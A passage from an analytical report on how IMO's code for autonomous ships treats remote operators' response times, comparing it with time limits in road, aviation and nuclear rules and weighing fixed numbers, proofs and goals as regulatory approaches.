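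IMO does not quite require that last step. Under paragraph 8.4, a ship enters fallback when it leaves its operational envelope, and an unanswered alert doesn't necessarily take it outside that envelope. But the envelope includes the division of tasks between people and systems, so designers can specify how soon an operator must respond. A late response then puts the ship outside its envelope and triggers fallback. Comparing T_DL with T_MR is one way to choose the limit. Without a limit, the ship could carry on after an unanswered alert.

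Under IMO's fallback provisions, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state, depending on the risk, and the company must be able to test how the ship enters and leaves each one. Machinery should keep supporting the fallback when the link to shore fails, and people ashore or the automation should be able to drop the anchor. Schipper and Hijdra asked for a fallback that lasts at least three minutes. IMO sets no minimum time, but the fallback should avoid harm until the ship returns to normal operation, which could take hours.

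If the ship goes beyond its predefined fallback state, the company has to use a contingency plan, which might mean sending a tug or putting a crew aboard. Either would take much longer to reach the ship than an operator ashore takes to reach a desk.

Chapter 13 of the code adds some early warning, giving the example of an alert when a critical system exceeds its operational design domain "or is about to" do so. An alert that comes only once the system is outside its domain could be too late for an operator who needs several minutes. IMO does not specify how early the alert should come, so designers have to work that out from how fast conditions can change and how long the operator needs.

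Alerts should help operators understand the consequences of a situation and let them judge which alert is most urgent. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. A desk that handles several ships should group alerts by ship and be able to pass a ship's alerts to another desk. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which is a high priority level. This is sensible because a network failure could leave one operator with several urgent decisions at once.

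Under the code, dedicated operators and the master should be able to take control during an emergency alarm until the emergency is over. If one person at a centre supervises six ships, this implies somebody else must be ready to supervise the other five. The code doesn't specify how soon that person must arrive.

IMO spells out how an unanswered alarm should escalate only for fire. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second one should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. The code doesn't say how long to wait before the second alarm, and on an uncrewed ship only people at the control stations would hear it. There is no direct counterpart to the bridge alarm that checks whether the operator is awake, though a flag state could ask for one.

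### Who has to show that the time is enough

The company or other body that applies for approval, which IMO calls the submitter, has to show that the ship is safe enough, and the flag state's administration decides whether it has. The two should agree on the criteria beforehand. The basic test is whether the ship achieves the safety expected of a conventional one.

This test doesn't translate directly into a response time. A conventional ship usually has an officer on the bridge, who can respond faster than someone in another room. The submitter could argue that the autonomous ship makes up for this by detecting traffic farther away or slowing down sooner. The administration would then have to compare the likely number of accidents, for which there is little evidence, instead of two response times.

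The process has five steps, which may overlap:

| Step | What the submitter provides | What it can show about time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | A description of how the ship will operate and a first risk assessment | Who supervises the ship, and from where |
| Preliminary approval | A full risk assessment, a list of who does what, and a test plan | Operators' workload, and how much time each danger allows |
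| Testing | Results from simulators and from the ship | How long operators really take |
| Final approval | A summary of the evidence and any limits on operation | Whether the times in the plan held up |
| Operation | Updates when something changes | Whether the old figures still apply |

The code has no instruction to state T_MR, but submitters would find it hard to complete these documents without a figure like it. The task list must cover normal, abnormal and emergency situations in enough detail for the administration to judge the operators' workload and the support they get. The test plan should cover faults, fallback states and unexpected inputs, including their timing. A thorough plan would therefore include an alert that arrives while the operator is busy with another ship.

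Remote operators should take part in testing under realistic conditions before the ship gets its certificates. During testing, the flag state may issue provisional certificates for a limited period and area. The ship should have extra safeguards at this stage, such as a different way of operating from the one in the final design. For example, a company that wants to operate without a crew might start with people aboard. But the crew could step in before the remote operator responds, which would hide some of the late responses the company needs to find out about. The company would need to record what the operator had done by the time the crew stepped in.

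Simulation may supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them. That safeguard is reasonable, but tests at sea can't provide enough data alone. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one takeover in 100 is late, an administration would need about 300 tests without a late takeover, because a system with a 1 percent failure rate would still pass 299 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Few companies could stage 300 emergencies on a real ship, so most of the trials would have to take place in a simulator, with enough tests at sea to check that operators respond similarly in both settings.

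Two flag states could require different response times from the same operator. A control centre needs a separate certificate and staffing document for each ship it operates. If the ships have different flags, each flag state has to approve the plan for sharing watches and other tasks between the ships. One might accept a four-minute response while another insists on two minutes, and the centre would then probably have to staff the shared desk for the stricter limit.

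After approval, the submitter has to repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment when a change in the software, equipment or assumptions alters how the ship operates, for example when the centre takes on a second ship. The ship's stored data should allow investigators to reconstruct its operations, including remote control and automated decisions. A company could use the same data to measure how long its operators take to decide in service and compare the results with the figure it gave for approval. It would have to extract the data regularly, because the rules don't require it to keep them for more than 30 days.

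### Classification societies and national authorities

Classification societies have long certified ships that run without someone continuously watching the engine room. DNV labels these ships E0, Bureau Veritas uses AUT-UMS and ClassNK uses M0. Their newer rules and guidelines for autonomous ships extend the idea to other functions, but they classify the operator's role differently.

Bureau Veritas's 2019 guidelines come closest to grading response times. They distinguish people who are available but may be away from the control station, those who stay at the station but may stop monitoring for short periods, and those who monitor and control the system all the time. Rødseth and colleagues use very similar categories but attach rough times to them, such as 20 minutes for a crew who may be asleep. An inspector can check an operator's location more easily than a response time, but location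 is a weaker guide to whether the operator will be ready in time.

DNV's class labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships took effect in 2025. They distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. The labels cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety separately, so a ship might have supervised autonomy for navigation and remote control for its engines. ClassNK's 2020 guidelines focus more on the operational design domain and on what happens when the system leaves it. Under either set of rules, a designer still needs evidence that the particular operator can respond in time.

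Norway's maritime authority has assessed ships that sail with a reduced crew or none case by case since 2020. Its guidance and the MASS Code both build on the same IMO guidelines for approving alternative designs, so a Norwegian company should find much of the Code's new process familiar. The United Kingdom added rules for uncrewed vessels under 24 metres to its workboat code in 2023. These rules cover remotely operated vessels, so they are written for a person in control rather than one who waits for an alert.

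### The trial phase and the mandatory code

Governments can now try out the voluntary code before IMO makes it binding. IMO plans to develop the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). The code would probably become binding through a new chapter of SOLAS.

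These dates may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), several delegations found them unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group on autonomous ships acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious. It still kept 2030 as the target for adoption but may reconsider that date.

The committee agreed in May 2026 to hold an experience-building phase, during which states and companies would report how the code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise it. Japan had proposed a standard form and three categories of feedback, while South Korea had proposed three stages modelled on IMO's earlier trial phase for ballast water rules. One Sea, an association of companies working on autonomous shipping, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines. Other participants warned against making the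 reporting too burdensome, especially for developing countries with few experts.

The committee will take this up at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so it has made no decisions there as of 5 December. The draft instructions for the working group include a framework for the phase, a reporting template and a specification for storing the data. The group would also write requests to the specialist sub-committees that are to review the code.

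If the template asks companies to report only accidents, nobody will be able to work out what share of takeovers was late. A more useful template would cover every takeover, including when the danger arose, when the alert came, where the operator was, when they gave the right command and how long they could have waited. Fifty ships with one takeover each a week would provide 2,600 cases a year, compared with the 32 participants in the Trondheim experiment. Companies might hesitate to share such records, so the rules on who may see them will affect how honest the reports are.

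There may be little time to collect them. If the committee agrees on a framework in December, only about a year will remain before work on the mandatory code is due to start, although reporting could continue while states negotiate the text. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that IMO does not have to complete the trial phase before it adopts the mandatory code. Some participants in the May session argued that the quality of the rules should matter more than meeting the 2030 date.

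Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on how humans and automation interact, but the IMO committee postponed them to this phase. Guidance on training remote operators is also due during the phase, with mandatory standards to follow. The adopted code lets flag states treat a control centre as part of a ship's bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules for a bridge can apply ashore, although one delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether a centre can count as part of the bridge.

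Under the adopted text, each ship should have only one responsible master at a time, but there is also no limit on how many ships one master may be responsible for. If two of a master's ships need a decision at once, time spent on one leaves less for the other. A flag state that approves the ships separately could easily miss this.

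## How road, aviation and nuclear rules set a time

IMO's code doesn't specify the operator's response time, but the rules for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants give times ranging from 2.5 seconds to half an hour. The range is wide partly because the figures limit different things. Some, like T_DL, set how long the machine must cope without a person, while others, like T_MR, are assumptions about how fast a person will respond.

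### Ten seconds on the motorway

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. When the system reaches its limits, it alerts the driver to take over, and it must escalate the alert within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to stop automatically, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first alert.

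The car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver before it begins to stop, but the rule doesn't require the driver to respond within that time. A manufacturer may set a longer wait. While it waits, the car must keep driving and brake hard if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin to stop immediately, so the driver may have the least time to respond to the most serious failures.

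A separate clause calls for "sufficient time" for a safe transition. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 kilometres an hour, the top speed when the regulation was new, about 200 metres would be enough. The UN has since more than doubled the permitted speed but kept the 10 seconds.

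The car must also check that the driver could respond to a takeover request. It must find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, requests a takeover. If a driver faints, the car might therefore drive on for 55 seconds before it begins to stop.

Negotiators started from much shorter times. In 2015, during talks on an earlier rule for automated steering, Japan proposed two to four seconds, depending on whether the road curved and whether a collision was imminent (*Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements*, 2015, on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules). Japan supported the proposal with a driving-simulator study (*Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time*, 2015, also on GlobalAutoRegs). According to notes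 on the same site, the carmakers' association OICA thought four seconds should be enough, the Netherlands suspected that the numbers were too low, and Sweden also had concerns about them.

### What drivers can do in ten seconds

Most drivers react well within the limit. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers faster or slower:

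| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |

These figures are hard to use in a rule because people who have more time use more of it, for example to check the mirrors. A measured takeover time therefore partly reflects the limit the experimenters set. In one study with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. A car that waited only 10 seconds would have started to stop before many of them took over. Researchers also tend to leave out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages too low.

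An earlier review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, though it noted that the driver's state and the situation matter. But accidents come from the slowest responses, which don't show up in an average. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, and they want designers to allow for the full range (Claims Journal, 2017). Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't show what time budget is safe.

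The effect of traffic is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer to take over in traffic. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that heavier traffic made takeovers faster. Both could be right, since traffic gives drivers more to look at but more reason to hurry.

Most of these experiments measure the time until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not the driver understands the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* by showing 34 people traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds and then asking them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Accuracy levelled off with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but people's judgement of the other cars' speeds was still improving at 20. In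 *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most people to take the wheel and perhaps to see where the other cars are, but not to judge their speeds well or drive as steadily as before.

Even an attentive driver may fail to act. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 28 percent of participants crashed, mainly because they trusted the car too much. They were looking at the obstacle and had their hands on the wheel, so they would have passed a readiness check based on either.

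Remote drivers may need longer because they start with a camera picture and no feel for the car. Experiments on remote driving, such as the lane-change test by Lim and colleagues, have mostly measured how link delay affects steering, not how long a driver needs to understand an unfamiliar scene. There is therefore little basis for applying the 10-second figure to remote driving, let alone to ships.

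### The new UN regulation and Germany's rules

The UN's next regulation relies less on fixed tests. In June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for fully automated driving, with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The requirements are not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185, the version under its 1958 agreement. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object by the end of January 2027.

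Under the new rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It must also monitor its cars in service. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The drafting group has listed remote assistance as a topic for later (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the regulation is unlikely to specify how quickly remote staff must respond to a car.

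Since 1 December 2025, a German ordinance has allowed people in a control station to drive cars with nobody at the wheel, in approved areas and as a five-year trial. Because the remote driver is driving throughout, the ordinance deals less with sudden requests for help than with losing the link, when the car has to reach a safe state by itself. For cars that hand control back to a driver on board, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the driver to be asked to take over with sufficient time in reserve, but does not specify how many seconds.

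### Five seconds in the cockpit

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its software allows the pilot five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, according to the FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011). If the system then strengthens or reverses its instruction, it allows two and a half seconds. The normal rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, so a pilot who starts five seconds late loses 125 feet of a separation that may be only a few hundred feet.

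Five seconds is plausibly enough because the pilot only has to obey a command. A pilot who had to assess the traffic first would need longer. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Pilots practise the response in simulators and should follow the instruction even if an air traffic controller says otherwise.

Pilots often fall short of the response assumed in the software. Kuchar and Drumm's *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) describes recorded responses in the airspace around Boston. Only 13 percent were as fast and strong as assumed. In 63 percent, the pilot went the right way but too slowly or gently, and in 24 percent the pilot went the wrong way. Some of the pilots who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and trusted their own judgement.

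Remote pilots get more time. DO-365, a standard from the US body RTCA, covers systems that detect other aircraft and help a remote pilot keep a safe distance. These systems should give a caution on average at least 55 seconds before another aircraft gets too close, and a warning at least 25 seconds before. "Too close" includes a buffer of about 35 seconds, so the warning comes roughly a minute before a possible collision. The pilot has time to agree on a manoeuvre with air traffic control after a caution, but should manoeuvre immediately after a warning. These times are based partly on NASA's simulator trials with remote pilots.

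If the pilot still hasn't acted when a collision is close, the aircraft may have to act alone. ACAS Xu, a newer collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, can carry out its own instructions without waiting for the pilot.

### Half an hour in the nuclear control room

In many countries, a nuclear plant's design must not rely on operators to act in the first minutes after an accident begins. This period is often 30 minutes, as in German standards. During that time, automatic systems have to shut the reactor down and keep it cool. Operators may still act, but the plant must be safe without their help.

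The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why operators need time to think. Within about five minutes, the operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because their instruments led them to believe the reactor had too much water, when it was actually losing water. Their quick response made the accident worse, and a rule about how soon they had to act would not have helped.

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first published in 1984, is more detailed. Its early editions set a minimum time for diagnosis, longer for more serious accidents, and added time for each control the operators had to work. Actions outside the control room were given more time. If the total exceeded the time available, designers had to automate the action or change the plant. The method resembles the comparison of T_MR with T_DL, except that T_MR comes from a formula instead of tests of the plant's own crew.

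In 2007, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff proposed that plants with digital protection systems should have an automatic backup whenever operators would have less than 30 minutes to act. Later guidance let a company rely on operators for faster actions if it showed by analysis and simulator trials that they could complete them in time. The staff would look more closely at cases where the time available exceeded the time required by less than 30 minutes.

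### What carries over to ships

| | Car on a motorway | Airliner with TCAS | Nuclear plant | Remotely supervised ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the rules | 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | 5 seconds to start a climb or descent | Often 30 minutes without operators | None |
| Speed | Up to 36 metres a second | Over 200 metres a second in cruise | Doesn't apply | Often 5 to 10 metres a second |
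| Time to stop | About 9 seconds | Can't stop | Shuts down in seconds but needs cooling for much longer | Up to about 13 minutes for a large ship |
| Training | Ordinary driving licence | Regular practice of this manoeuvre | Licence, written procedures and simulators | Seafarer's certificate, with standards for remote work still to come |
| Where the person is | In the driver's seat | In the cockpit | In a control room | Ashore |
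| Situations foreseen | A limited type of road | One kind of danger, with a few set responses | A list of analysed accidents | An open mix of traffic, weather and faults |

The 13 minutes is how long a 200-metre ship takes to stop from 15 knots if it slows evenly over 15 ship lengths, the longest stopping distance that IMO's manoeuvring standards normally allow. Turning is usually quicker, if there is room.

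On the motorway, the car waits 10 seconds for an answer, about as long as it then takes to stop. The large ship travels only 77 metres in 10 seconds, but if it waited a minute for an answer, it could still need another 13 minutes to stop. A fallback that relies on stopping the ship therefore has to begin long before the danger is close, often before anyone can be sure there is a danger.

The five seconds in the cockpit depend on three things that a remote operator usually lacks: a clear command, practice in following it, and a system that coordinates the opposite manoeuvre with the other vehicle. Ships have no equivalent way of coordinating. The collision regulations specify what each ship should do, but the other ship may not comply, and the operator may have to use the radio to find out. A designer could still train operators to carry out one simple command, such as stopping the engine.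 That might save time in a narrow channel, but it would be dangerous where stopping is the wrong response.

The nuclear operator is in some ways the closest counterpart to the remote operator of a ship. Both rely on instruments to monitor a distant machine, wait a long time for rare events, and can make things worse by acting on a misunderstanding. But a remote operator may be responsible for several ships and may meet a combination of traffic and weather that no written procedure covers. A ship also moves into new dangers during a half-hour wait. Designers could adopt the nuclear principle that the machine should need no human action at first, without adopting the 30-minute period.

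The check on whether the person can respond is the part of the road rules that transfers best to ships. A control centre could warn a supervisor if an operator seems absent or asleep, before any ship needs help. This would make a company's claimed T_MR more credible, though a camera that detects open eyes can't show which ship the operator is thinking about.

Research methods could also transfer between sectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that road research had clearer and more quantitative approaches to human factors than other sectors, and suggested that those sectors develop their own measures. Their review drew on 41 road studies and only nine maritime ones.

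### A number, a proof or a goal

An inspector can check a fixed time with a stopwatch, and a company can't negotiate it down when it wants each operator to watch one more ship. A fixed time also gives every company the same minimum, including those without the staff to run experiments. The 30-minute convention is the best evidence that this approach can work. Because designers couldn't count on operators to act in that time, they had to build automatic protection.

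It works there because it constrains the machine, which engineers can change. The five seconds in the cockpit are an assumption about how quickly pilots respond, and writing that assumption into software didn't make the pilots around Boston respond faster. Similarly, a rule that remote operators must understand a situation within a minute wouldn't make them able to do it.

A required time that suits one operation may be wrong for another. Suppose a rule required every autonomous ship to allow two minutes between an alert and the last useful moment to act. Two companies could both say they had met the rule, even though two minutes might be generous for an operator at a desk overseeing one ferry and far too short for a captain asleep in a cabin.

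People also design to the number. Three ways of doing so seem likely at sea:

- A company might count an alert as answered when the operator presses a button. Operators would then press it at once and start reading afterwards, and the records would show perfect compliance. On the road, a driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, which shows where the driver is looking but not what the driver has understood.
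- Designers might use a harsher alarm to get hands on the controls sooner. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. They advise against treating a low average takeover time as a design target.
- Software that could give four minutes' warning might wait until two, because later alerts produce fewer false alarms. The legal minimum would then become the usual warning time.

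Requiring proof for each operation avoids most of this if the company has to show how long its own operators take to give the right command, in its own control room and with its own number of ships. The NRC's later guidance requires roughly this. Requiring such proof also rewards good design, because a company whose display helps people understand faster can prove a shorter time and use it.

But a proof is only as reliable as its tests, which the company usually chooses, and guidance on those tests can be loosened. In April 2026, for example, the European Commission proposed simplifying the new UN regulation's guidance on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the revised text no longer refers to the number of users or to statistical methods for choosing it. The text would only encourage the manufacturer to justify its choice of scenarios.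 Another Commission proposal, however, encourages manufacturers to show calculations for their number of participants and to test people other than their own engineers. A maritime administration that set no rules on these points might accept a response time based on six trained volunteers who knew that an alert was coming.

Proof is also expensive, and small companies may not be able to stage the hundreds of takeovers that a convincing test needs. Different officials can also reach different decisions. Orzechowski (2025), in *Autonomous inland shipping*, argues that authorising new technology only by exception falls short of good regulation, which should be transparent and consistent. She is criticising the exemption of trial ships from existing rules, but companies could face the same problem if they had to negotiate every response time separately.

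A goal, such as IMO's "ample time", lets companies choose how to meet it. It can also remain useful as technology changes. When the UN raised the top speed for automated lane keeping, "sufficient time" still made sense, but a car at the new top speed would travel more than twice as far in the 10 seconds. Orzechowski favours rules that provide legal certainty without being too technically specific, and that leave the industry some flexibility in how to comply.

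If a rule sets only a goal, nobody knows beforehand whether they have met it. A designer may believe that 90 seconds is enough and learn from an accident investigator that it was not. Companies also have a financial reason to interpret the goal as requiring less time, because a company that allows one minute can run the same ships with fewer people than a competitor that allows three, until something goes wrong.

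In practice, regulators combine the three kinds of rule. Regulation 157 sets a goal ("sufficient time") and a number (10 seconds), and it requires proof from the manufacturer that the car can detect whether the driver is available. For ships, it would help to work out which kind of rule suits each part of a takeover.

Fixed numbers suit the parts of a rule that don't depend on an operator's understanding. A rule could cap how long an alert may go unanswered before the ship starts its fallback, or set how long the fallback must last without help. These figures might differ between a harbour and the open sea. An inspector could test any ship against them without recruiting operators.

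The time a person needs to understand the situation varies too much for a single figure, so each company should have to prove its own. The rule should set the test method instead of the result. It should specify when the clock starts, that it stops when the operator gives the right command and not merely when they press a button, how many people the company must test, and what share of them may be late. Two flag states that use the same method could still accept different risks, but they would be comparing the same quantity.

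A company without such proof could use a long default time. If the default were ten minutes, the longest answer captains gave for emergencies, a company whose ship could cope alone for 15 minutes would not need to run an experiment. A company that wanted to save money by relying on a one-minute response would have to pay for evidence that its operators could manage it.

A ten-minute default is open to two serious objections. It would be a guess, as the early figures for cars were, and it might become permanent because nobody wants responsibility for shortening it. It would also rule out many coastal and harbour operations until somebody had run the trials, including some that are already safer than the crewed ships they would replace. Regulators could reduce both problems by setting a date to review the default and by letting companies with similar control rooms and tasks pool their results.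 A default that is too long causes some delay and expense, but if it is too short, operators will respond too late. A single short figure for every ship would carry the same risk.
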